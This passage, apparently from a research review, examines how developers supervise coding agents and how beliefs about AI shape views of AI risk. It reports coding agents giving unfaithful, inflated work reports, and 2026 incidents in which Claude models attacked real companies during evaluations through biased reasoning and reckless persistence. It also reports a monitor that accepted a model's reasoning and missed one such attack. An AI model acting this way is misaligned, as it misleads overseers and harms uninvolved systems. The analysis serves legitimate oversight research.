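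A general warning can backfire in the way Puppart and Aru describe. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 recommendations, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong, and a user accepts 80% of each kind. The user accepts 56 right ones and rejects 6 wrong ones, which makes 62 good decisions. If a lesson on the model's failings makes the user equally suspicious of every recommendation, and acceptance falls to 60%, the user accepts 42 right ones and rejects 12 wrong ones, which makes 54 good decisions. The user is more cautious but makes worse decisions, because the lesson didn't help them tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

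A corrected theory is more useful when it identifies which answers are risky. Someone who learns that a chatbot without search has no register of court cases knows to check every citation, but has no new reason to doubt its summary of a ruling they pasted in. The lesson in Rismani and colleagues' experiment gave viewers no such reason to proofread for spelling. Users also need a way to check the answers, which Theta's readers lacked, and they have to recognise the risk while absorbed in a task, which most of the students with the agreeable chatbot failed to do. Clerc's workshop may have worked because it lasted longer or involved more practice, but nobody has yet varied these conditions one at a time.

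PatchLens may have taught a habit of this practical kind, though its test was not designed to measure it. In the PatchLens group, 21 of 32 people wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group. Many adapted experiments from the lesson. One participant gave the model the text "Earlier I told you my favorite kind of pet" to continue, although they had told it no such thing. The model had only the prompt, so it could only guess. A user could mention a favorite kind of pet to any chatbot, then try the same prompt in a new chat to learn whether that product carries information from one chat to the next.

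## How developers check and supervise AI-written code

Developers who let an agent change a project can check its work by reading every altered line, running the program, running automated tests, approving each command before the agent executes it, or reading the agent's summary at the end. These checks take different amounts of time and catch different mistakes. The evidence on which checks developers use comes mostly from 2025 and 2026 and includes direct observation, product logs, and developers' own accounts.

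### Reading every change, or only watching the result

For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 developers use coding agents for 45 minutes each and then interviewed them, between August and October 2025. All the developers had at least three years' professional experience and chose their own tasks. Nine worked in a field they knew well, and all nine reviewed every change the agent made. Three had unfamiliar tasks and let the agent lead the implementation. They did not always read the code, but they watched closely what the program did, and two refused to let the agent install extra software packages. The last developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain how an unfamiliar system fitted together.

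Twelve of the 13 had the agent write code. Three of them skipped reading some of it, and they were the three with unfamiliar tasks. If familiarity made no difference, the chance of that would be 1 in 220. The paper also lists one of the nine careful readers as working outside their field. If that is correct, the chance rises to 1 in 55, which is still hard to attribute to luck.

The people least able to judge AI-written code also read the least of it. This is understandable, because reading code in an unfamiliar framework is slow and may reveal little. But as a result they mostly notice faults that show up when the program runs, so they can miss security holes, which usually don't show up that way.

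Huang and colleagues conclude that professionals control their agents instead of "vibe coding" with little reading of the code. Their evidence is stronger on control than on how much developers read. For example, two participants had plans of more than 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. The researchers also surveyed 99 experienced developers, who said they modified the agent's code about half the time. These may be unusually engaged users, because the researchers recruited them through AI-related projects on GitHub and only 6% of the people contacted responded.

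For *Good Vibrations?*, a study of vibe coding, Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues (2025) analysed 134 Reddit and LinkedIn posts with over 5,000 comments, and interviewed 11 practitioners in June and July 2025. Many vibe coders valued "flow", the pleasant state of being absorbed in a task. Pimenova and colleagues propose that trust in the AI determines whether developers hand work over to it or build jointly with it. They propose that trust also sustains flow, presumably because inspecting every line would interrupt it. The vibe coders also complained about unreliable output, difficult debugging and the burden of reviewing code.

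The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because the same developer may treat different projects differently. One respondent in Huang and colleagues' study thought a prototype of about 2,000 lines could "even be vibe coded efficiently", but warned that an agent's architectural decisions could cause trouble later.

### Security worries that did not reach the prompt

*From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) makes the gap between what developers say and what they do easier to see, because the same people did both within an hour. The researchers recruited 15 professional software engineers between November 2025 and January 2026 and interviewed them about security. Fourteen then did a coding task with Gemini CLI, a command-line agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro. The instructions did not mention security, but each task included something a careful engineer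 would worry about.

One task was to build the part of a website that updates a user's profile. One participant's agent wrote code that took the user's identity from the incoming request instead of a secure login session, so anyone could edit another person's profile by sending a different ID. The participant noticed this immediately. Another participant, on a different task, asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and it described a kind of attack he had not thought of. The other 12 participants caught no security problem beyond what the task described.

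According to most of the paper, all 14 participants left security out of their first prompt, although one passage gives the number as 12. Either figure is striking because they had just been interviewed about security. Several engineers had described AI as a junior colleague whose work they would check, and one said he trusted it "but not 100%". Those who held this view did not consistently write prompts that reflected it. Bappy and colleagues conclude that the junior-colleague model shapes how engineers describe their work more reliably than how they do it.

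The setting probably exaggerated the gap. One participant was satisfied with the agent's output in the study but said he would not have accepted it at work. The paper also presents it as informative that the two successful participants came from different generations, one trained before AI tools were common and one who started work as they spread. But two successes are too few to tell us much, whichever groups they came from. Even if both had come from the same four-person group, there would have been about a 7% probability of that happening by chance.

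### Less writing, but how much more checking?

For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers who used these assistants, 158 in October 2024 and 101 in April 2025, with 95 answering both times. Most used GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. In the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code than they would without AI. Their answers also shifted from creating code towards verifying it. Vella and Blincoe propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing, evaluating and correcting what an AI produces.

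The balance shifted partly because engineers spent even less time creating code, not because they were checking a lot more. In the second survey, reviewing code averaged only 3.15 on a scale where 3 meant "about the same" amount of time as without AI. Testing stayed below 3, so on average these engineers thought they spent less time testing than they would without AI.

In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had 76 people, most recruited in university classes, complete a programming task and then label what they were doing at each point in a screen recording. Those using AI devoted more of their activity to creating code and to evaluating and verifying results than those working without it. But the researchers put people who rarely or never used AI for programming in the group without it, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

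A software architect interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026) also said that manually reviewing an AI-written implementation took three to four times as long as generating it. Stolze and Strässle interviewed five practitioners, drawn from a survey of 50 alumni of their Swiss university in late 2025. They found that teams were spreading supervision over three layers. Engineers wrote down more of their requirements before the AI started, automated checks rejected code that broke set rules, and people concentrated on architecture and long-term maintenance.

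One engineer said, "If a rule is relevant, it must be enforced through linting", or software that scans code for violations. A rule enforced this way is firmer than one in a prompt. Human scrutiny varied with the stakes. Developers might not need to understand every line of a short-lived prototype, but someone had to understand every statement in a change to a live database. Five interviews are too few to show how common these arrangements are, and in the wider survey only 13 of the 50 respondents used files of standing instructions for their AI tools.

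### A lecture on how Copilot works

*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Rexin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether learning how a language model works changes a programmer's attitude. The study took place in spring 2025 with 71 computer science students in an advanced course at the University of California, San Diego, about half of whom had never used Copilot. The students attended an 80-minute session that included ten minutes on context, training data, probability and the randomness of output, followed by demonstrations and practice. They then had ten days to add a feature to an existing program of about 23,500 lines.

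| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Before lecture | After lecture | After project |
|---|---|---|---|
| I know what Copilot will do next time because I understand how it behaves | 2.59 | 3.58 | 3.83 |
| I believe its output even when I'm not certain it is correct | 2.42 | 2.49 | 2.55 |
| Overall, I trust Copilot | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |

(The statements are slightly reworded.) The lecture made students much more confident that they could predict Copilot, even though it had just taught them about randomness. It hardly changed their willingness to believe output they had not verified, which was the statement closest to over-reliance.

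When asked directly after the project, 39% of students said their trust had risen since the start and 37% said it had fallen. More than a third wrote that Copilot needs a competent programmer to do or correct part of the work. One student gave Copilot the entire code base and asked many times, but still had to find the right file themselves. Because the study had no comparison group, it can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the demonstrations. It also measured attitudes, so it can't show whether anyone tested their code more carefully.

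### Approving commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests.

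A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention. If only one command in 100 should be refused, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99%. Anthropic points out that users of the same product reject 39% of Claude's plans. Closer attention probably explains some of this difference, but a plan also contains more to disagree with than a command to list the files in a folder.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real database. Those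 who got through 50 requests may also have been clicking quickly from the start.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which it says blocked 89% of the same commands. It therefore had an interest in showing that human approval works badly. It still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

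Many users had already stopped approving individual actions. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) found that people increasingly let Claude run without manual approval as they gained experience. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reports the study's figures as roughly 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions and over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic describes this as a steady accumulation of trust, but acknowledges that manual approval was the default, so some of the rise may come from users changing the setting to suit their preferences. People who never came to trust the product may also have left before their 750th session.

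Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. This fits a change from approving steps in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. A developer who has switched off permission requests needs to interrupt, because the agent no longer pauses. The change may be sensible for mistakes that a developer can undo, but it gives no protection against a deletion that takes half a second, which is too fast to interrupt.

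### Developers who felt faster than they were

Several of these studies rely on developers' descriptions of their own work, which can be badly wrong. In an update on its productivity trials, the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) restates its earlier finding that AI tools slowed down experienced open-source developers in early 2025. The trial randomly assigned 16 developers' tasks to be done with or without AI, and tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Vella and Blincoe note that the developers nevertheless estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%.

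The slowdown finding is out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. AI now seemed to reduce task times by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable because between 30% and 50% of the developers chose not to submit some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. By July 2026, METR (2026) estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of researchers at Anthropic, assuming that each line of code was as good and as concise as before.

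The error in perception still matters, although nobody has measured it as directly since. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier result. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more measures. METR could inspect published work from two of them and judged that both had overstated the increase.

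Developers still had some idea of where AI would help, even if they misjudged how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the second trial and estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save a lot of time.

Developers can probably remember whether they read a change more accurately than they can estimate how long a task would have taken without AI. METR's result therefore casts more doubt on Vella and Blincoe's surveys, which asked for estimates of this kind, than on Huang and colleagues' observations of people reading code.

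### Reading the agent's report

When an agent works for an hour and changes dozens of files, a developer may read its final report before the code, or instead of it. The report is also model output, so its claims may not match the test results in the model's context.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared agents' reports of their work with records of what they had done. In a random sample of 435 reports from SWE-chat, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support, and 57 contained three or more. The paper's detection statistics imply that about one in five checkable claims was unfaithful. Some of these claims may still have been true, because the paper's definition of unfaithful includes claims that went beyond the agent's evidence.

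The researchers separately examined 339 unfaithful claims that the agent admitted or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing substantial work.

| What the agent reported | What the records showed | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|---|
| The job was "Done", with 225 tests passing | The agent had sent the changes to the main repository, but the pull request (a proposal to merge code) used a contributor's separate copy | The pull request still showed conflicts |
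| Database tables would exist before the program needed them | The set-up routine discarded every command, because each block began with a comment | The user restarted the server and got the same errors |
| The live site was "deployed and healthy" | The healthy result was for an older version, and the new one had not started | Later checks found the old version running |
| A plugin should "start normally" | The test had used a stand-in for the real service | The user tried the plugin and it hung |
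| Pending tasks had gone from 6 to 14 | Four new tasks made 10 | The user asked about the jump |

Reading the code carefully might have exposed the faulty database routine. It would not have helped with the live site or the pull request, where the code was fine but had gone to the wrong place. In those cases the developer had to look at the running system or the pull request. Passing tests did not help either, because they tested something other than the claims in the report.

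Dealing with a disputed claim typically took three more messages from the user and about six minutes of recorded agent time, not counting the user's reading and thinking time. These figures cover only cases that users noticed. The cases came from a larger collection of developers' objections by Tang and colleagues, who found a visible resolution in only 9% of episodes. Of those resolutions, 91% required an explicit correction from the developer. Their method starts with a developer's objection, so it leaves out mistakes that agents corrected unprompted.

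A second model can do some of the checking. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report with the session's records and asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught about 60% of them. A version with instructions based on the patterns the researchers had found caught 87%, with fewer false alarms. A developer who just asks another model whether a report is accurate would still miss many errors.

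### Theories and circumstances

None of these studies measured developers' theories of how a model works and then tracked how they checked its output, so we don't know how much of the behaviour the theories explain. But checking varies a great deal even when the theory probably stays the same. Claude Code's users presumably did not change their view of language models between reading a plan and reading a permission request. Testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but a new theory of LLMs doesn't seem the most likely reason. They may have been tired, or they may have reasoned that after 50 harmless requests the next one was likely to be harmless too. That is a belief about the agent's record, which is compatible with any of the five folk theories.

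Familiarity with the task is most clearly linked to whether developers read the code, at least in Huang and colleagues' small sample. Interface design determines when developers have to make a choice and what happens if they do nothing. Team rules can make an individual's beliefs irrelevant, as when an automated check rejects the code. The evidence on deadlines is thinner. One of Bappy and colleagues' engineers blamed executives for pushing AI adoption too hard, and developers must fit slow reviews around other work, but none of these studies compared developers who had more time with those who had less.

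Folk theories may influence which mistakes people look for. In ordinary software, the message "upload complete" usually appears because the program has confirmed the upload. A developer who applies the program theory to an agent's report may assume that "all tests pass" has been confirmed in the same way. Someone who thinks of the agent as a junior colleague has a reason to review its code, but may still assume that it knows what it did. One engineer in Bappy and colleagues' study thought AI tools sometimes retrieved cached responses, because the tools kept offering the same solution. This version of the lookup theory would encourage a developer to blame the cache when the prompt or the model's training is the more likely cause.

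As in Rismani and colleagues' writing-assistant experiment, a better theory of the model does not guarantee that a developer will check the right thing. A developer who fully understood token prediction could still have read "Done", seen 225 passing tests and moved on. The user who caught the mistake had opened the pull request and seen that it still had conflicts.

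## Beliefs about AI as a tool or an agent, and responses to safety arguments

People who see AI systems as tools look for danger mainly in careless or malicious users. People who see them as agents, meaning things that pursue goals, also worry that the systems might act against their users' wishes. Both views are broader than the five folk theories. The lookup, autocomplete and program theories fit the tool view. The mind theory leads to the agent view, but a person can hold the agent view without accepting the mind theory, since a system might pursue a goal persistently and feel nothing. A coding agent is an agent in the technical sense, but someone with the tool view would deny that it has goals of its own.

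### Two sets of beliefs among AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the beliefs behind experts' very different estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of those emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Most of the AI safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship programme where Field did the study.

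Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and six of these relate to the views of AI as a tool or an agent. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement (slightly shortened) | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
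|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
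| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two, and Field calls this set of beliefs "AI as a controllable tool". The fourth and fifth statements belong to the opposing set, "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People who saw AI as a controllable tool also tended to want AGI sooner.

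Field describes these as two distinct world views, but the analysis grouped statements rather than people, and many respondents must have held a mixture of the two. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were overstated, at least 20% agreed with both. A person can reasonably take a risk seriously and still think that others exaggerate it.

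Safety researchers were also only slightly more likely than academics to expect self-preservation drives in AI, but they were much more doubtful that people could always turn an AI off. Many academics and engineers evidently expect such drives to appear but think they can be dealt with.

### Does knowing the literature change the view?

Field also asked respondents how well they knew four terms from AI safety research. *AI alignment* is the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests. *Scalable oversight* covers methods for supervising and evaluating AI systems as they become more capable than people. *Instrumental convergence* is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying in operation, whatever their main goal is. *Coherent extrapolated volition* is the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were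 wiser, better informed and had longer to think.

Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Among those who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

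There is only weak evidence that learning about safety arguments makes people take catastrophic AI risks more seriously. The correlation between familiarity with the term "instrumental convergence" and the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

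A handful of safety researchers may explain a good part of the gap on turning AIs off. Field's occupation percentages fit 86 answers better than 111, which would mean eight respondents were safety researchers. Their average ratings are all multiples of one seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. With seven people, an average of 1.29 means that none of them agreed that we can always turn AIs off. The 15% in the other comparison is only three or four people. If all seven safety researchers knew the term, leaving them out would raise the 15% to between 21% and 23%, and the remaining difference from 41% could be chance in a sample this small.

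Self-selection is a further problem, since people who cared about AI safety may have been more likely to answer. Field also overstates how unfamiliar the experts were by writing in the abstract that only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence. In the results, 21% knew it well or fairly well, 16% knew a little, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. At least 37% had therefore heard of the term.

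Most respondents barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", but about half expected self-preservation drives to emerge, which is close to what the idea predicts. A developer might reach that conclusion without knowing the term, by reasoning that an agent can't finish a long job if somebody stops it halfway.

Field based the nine statements on objections that AI researchers had raised in interviews with Vael Gates in February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Gates put two arguments to 97 machine-learning researchers. One was that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and the other was that such systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut down. For each argument, more than half of the researchers called it valid at some point and more than half called it invalid, so some did both.

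The most common objections to the shutdown argument were that designers would not give a system a goal that led to this behaviour, and that human or automated oversight would prevent it. Like the tool view, both assume that people will stay in control, but neither depends on the claim that a model only predicts text. Researchers who had heard of AI alignment were only slightly more likely to accept the first argument than those who had not, which also suggests that unfamiliarity explains at most part of the scepticism.

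### What happens when people hear the arguments

If experts are sceptical because they don't know the arguments, reading the arguments should make them more concerned. Field tested this by randomly assigning each survey respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings about advanced technology: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future, *Situational Awareness*. The fourth, an ordinary WIRED article about AI, was the baseline.

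Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, but no reading clearly changed their views. Concern rose slightly overall, but the increase could have been due to chance. Field interprets the lack of clear change as a sign that the two world views are robust and that people may be defensive about them. But only 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 per reading. Comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only a large effect, roughly 0.85 standard deviations.

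The readings were also only a few pages long. One respondent objected to an argument that extrapolated from past improvements in AI, saying that trends don't predict the future, and had no chance to hear a reply. In Gates's interviews, where the researchers could argue back, 51% said five or six months later that the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Gates had no comparison group, and people may overstate the effect when an interviewer asks about it, so the figure doesn't prove that conversation works better than reading.

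Newcomers may be easier to persuade than experts. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Soares argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction, and then Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes. Among other counterarguments, Kestin suggested that LLMs might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing and so may interpret human goals better.

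Before and after the event, participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. They chose from seven probability ranges. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had previously heard a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who described their exposure as "expert level", none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

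Ten experts are too few to show that experts resist the arguments. Among people who had heard "a great deal" about the arguments, 22% raised their estimates. If the ten experts had been equally likely to raise theirs, there would have been an 8% chance that none of them did. The event had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend, and one of the researchers was the speaker. Although the survey was anonymous, people who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to give higher answers.

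Familiarity with the arguments was not significantly associated with people's estimates before the talk. This differs from Field's finding, but the audience for an evening talk about extinction probably included few people who knew the arguments well and dismissed them. Kestin and Soares did not ask people how they thought AI works, so the newcomers may have changed their estimates without changing whether they saw AI as a tool or an agent.

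### Knowledge and concern among the public

Among the general public, people who know more about what AI can do seem more worried about it. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 79% of those who scored high on knowledge of AI capabilities considered potential human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored low. For the possibility that AI becomes impossible to control, the figures were 77% and 52%. The high-scoring group had roughly 480 people and the low-scoring group roughly 300, so these differences are too large to be sampling error.

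However, the score partly measures the view it is meant to explain. Respondents gained one point for knowing that AI can already deceive humans and another for knowing that it can act to prevent its own shutdown. Someone who believes both already accepts much of the agent view, and someone who thinks of AI as a simple tool would probably get both wrong. These were only two of 16 questions, so they can't account for the whole gap. But respondents also scored higher on the test as a whole if they believed that AI can already do a lot, and people who believe that have more reason to fear a stronger version.

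Low scorers may also have been less willing to call anything a good reason. On average, high scorers were 8 percentage points more likely than low scorers to call a benefit of superhuman AI a good reason to develop it, and 25 points more likely to call a risk a good reason not to. A general reluctance to endorse reasons might therefore explain about a third of the difference on risks. The question also did not measure how likely people thought extinction was, since someone could consider it very improbable and still think even a small chance was a good reason to stop.

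Bryson Gillette reports that 52% of respondents who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, the highest figure it gives for any group. Support was 46% among people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, and 39% each among tech workers, daily users of AI and people with low scores.

Even so, more AI workers supported heavily regulated development than any other approach, so at least a few must have supported both. They may have rated each policy separately. Bryson Gillette does not report how many AI workers were in the sample, but in a general survey of 2,000 adults the number was probably small. AI workers may also have had a financial interest in fast development, whatever they believed about how AI works.

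The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) calls the results "a clear mandate for policymakers". The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and a headline on its press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) cites polling in support of the ban. Respondents also read descriptions of advanced AI before they answered, including one which stated that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. That description also mentioned the benefits and the controversy, but people with no firm view may have taken their ideas about the danger from it.

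### From "it only predicts text" to "it can't be dangerous"

Some people dismiss safety arguments because they hold the autocomplete theory. They argue that a language model only guesses the next word, that a program that only does this can't have goals, and that a system without goals can't be dangerous.

The computer scientist Cal Newport makes the best case for the first two in *When it Comes to AI*. He stresses that the same frozen network produces every word of every answer. Such a model does no computation between requests, and nothing inside it updates as the world changes. Newport concludes that it can't want things to happen, make plans or learn, though he accepts that the network can encode an impressive amount of understanding.

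In his podcast episode *The Case Against Superintelligence*, Newport argued that current systems are unpredictable but not uncontrollable. He does not think agents change this. dotterrer's *In Defense of Superintelligence* quotes him describing an agent as "just a normal program" that calls a word guesser many times. People can't always predict the words, but Newport sees no intentions or plans behind them.

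This is a good argument against the idea that a model sits resentfully thinking between conversations, but it is less convincing against the idea that a model has plans and goals in a weaker sense. Anthropic's experiment with rhymes showed that a model can prepare for a later word while producing one word at a time. An agent's context also grows with each error message or test result, so a fixed network can keep working on one task for hours and change its approach when something fails. Even a simple device with fixed wiring, such as a thermostat, can adjust to changes and keep a room at the chosen temperature.

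The journalist Kelsey Piper gives a different reply in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, published in The Argument. Piper asked GPT-2, an old model that was not trained to follow instructions, who the president was in 1880. It treated the question as the start of a sentence and continued with invented history. ChatGPT answers the question because it was further trained on instructions and human ratings, which Piper considers the source of most of the intelligent behaviour people see.

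The demonstration is a little unfair, as Piper partly concedes, because GPT-2 is also much smaller than any current model. A reader replied that later training only changes the probabilities the model assigns to words, so the result is still a next-token predictor. That is correct, but "it predicts the next token" describes only the form of the output, not what the training has favoured. If developers reward a model for solving problems, they make the words that lead to a solution more likely.

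Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that the objection that an AI is just a next-token predictor confuses levels of description. At the level where an AI predicts the next token, a person also predicts what they will sense next. If that description doesn't rule out goals in people, it can't by itself rule them out in AI. The comparison doesn't show that LLMs have goals, though, and defenders of the autocomplete theory could point to many differences between a model and a person.

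The third part of the argument is the weakest, because a system can do harm without wanting anything. The agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database needed only a connection to it and permission to delete. Many people who firmly hold the tool view also warn of serious harm. Bender and Gebru's "stochastic parrots" paper was largely a warning about harms. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), of the US privacy group EPIC, insist that generative AI systems are "products—not people", and argue that treating them as people makes their harms worse and gives large technology companies more control over the debate about regulation.

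In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that making LLMs bigger won't be nearly enough. But he still expects AI companies to cause "cyber mayhem" if they carry on as they are, and he wants outside intervention. The academic thesis "AI as Normal Technology" is similarly moderate. As Prospect describes it, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks AI will matter as much as electricity or the internet, neither of which created a new species or required people to rebuild their laws and politics from scratch.

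A more defensible version of the argument is therefore that current LLMs predict text, so they won't lead to an AI that escapes human control. Whether this is true depends on what later systems are like. Only 27% of Field's respondents thought existing methods could produce AGI, and safety researchers were much more likely to think so than academics or engineers. One respondent said the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about LLMs. Someone could agree with Newport about today's models and still worry about what companies build next.

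Piper criticizes the autocomplete theory but accepts that AI may never develop the kind of will that could conflict with humanity. Showing that an LLM does more than repeat familiar phrases removes one reason for dismissing the risk, but it does not establish how large the risk is.

### The 2026 incidents, read two ways

In 2026 several AI companies reported that their agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks and broken into real computer systems. The best-documented cases happened while Anthropic was testing how well its Claude models could carry out cyberattacks. The model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's network. According to the prompts, it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

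| Model | What happened | What Anthropic found when it re-ran parts of the session |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, after its written reasoning had identified the company as real | It was much less likely to continue when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed | Stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
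| An internal research model | It broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped once its reasoning concluded that the system was real | It carried on in most of the re-runs |

The first account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), mostly supports the tool view. The company judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. People had left the connection open, switched off the usual safeguards and asked for an attack without listing which systems were off limits. Anthropic found no sign that any model had pursued a goal of its own.

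Newport interprets that summer's incidents in the same way. In a separate case, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Newport compares OpenAI to a company that sends a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping that one will win a navigation contest. He thinks the people were reckless with fairly ordinary technology.

In September, after a fuller investigation, Anthropic largely withdrew its first conclusion, that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. Its main evidence had been that the models wrote this in their reasoning, and the company decided that it should not have relied on that. Anthropic had in effect acted on the reasoning theory. When it tested one of its automated monitors on the Mythos 5 session, the monitor also accepted the model's reasoning that nothing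 was real, and it missed the attack.

Anthropic now describes two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue, and recklessness, which means persisting with a task even when this could cause harm. Both descriptions fit the agent view better, because they concern how the model pursues a goal. The re-runs are better evidence of these faults than the written reasoning is. If a false belief had caused the Mythos 5 attack, making it clearer that the internet was real should have reduced the attacks, but it mostly didn't. Separate copies of Mythos 5 also recognised the same evidence as signs of a real system much more often when shown it without the rest of the session.

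Anthropic still found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight in these cases, so they offer little support for the strongest version of the agent view, in which AI develops drives for survival and control. But the models pursued what Anthropic had asked for by means that nobody there wanted. That is a greater problem for a simple version of the tool view, in which a system does what people ask and things go wrong only when they ask for something bad.

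A defender of the tool view could reply that engineers would call a machine that does its job in a harmful way defective. This is a fair point, and it would lead to many of the same precautions. The two readings differ more in what they would lead developers to fix. Isolating the test environment is the remedy if the open connection was the main fault, but if the model's persistence was a fault too, its developers also have to change how they train it, because a model like this may find another gap. Anthropic is doing both. In later simulations of the Mythos 5 case, two newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

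Misconfiguration doesn't explain every case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in a test where the model took a series of unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a related problem outside cybersecurity tests. The persistence that allows a model to solve long, difficult problems also gives it more opportunities to do things nobody wants, and OpenAI paused internal use of one such model after failures that earlier tests had not caught.

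*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled by METR, includes 25 cases that combined some overreach with some deception. The list can't show how often agents behave this way because it leaves out sessions without incidents. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything.

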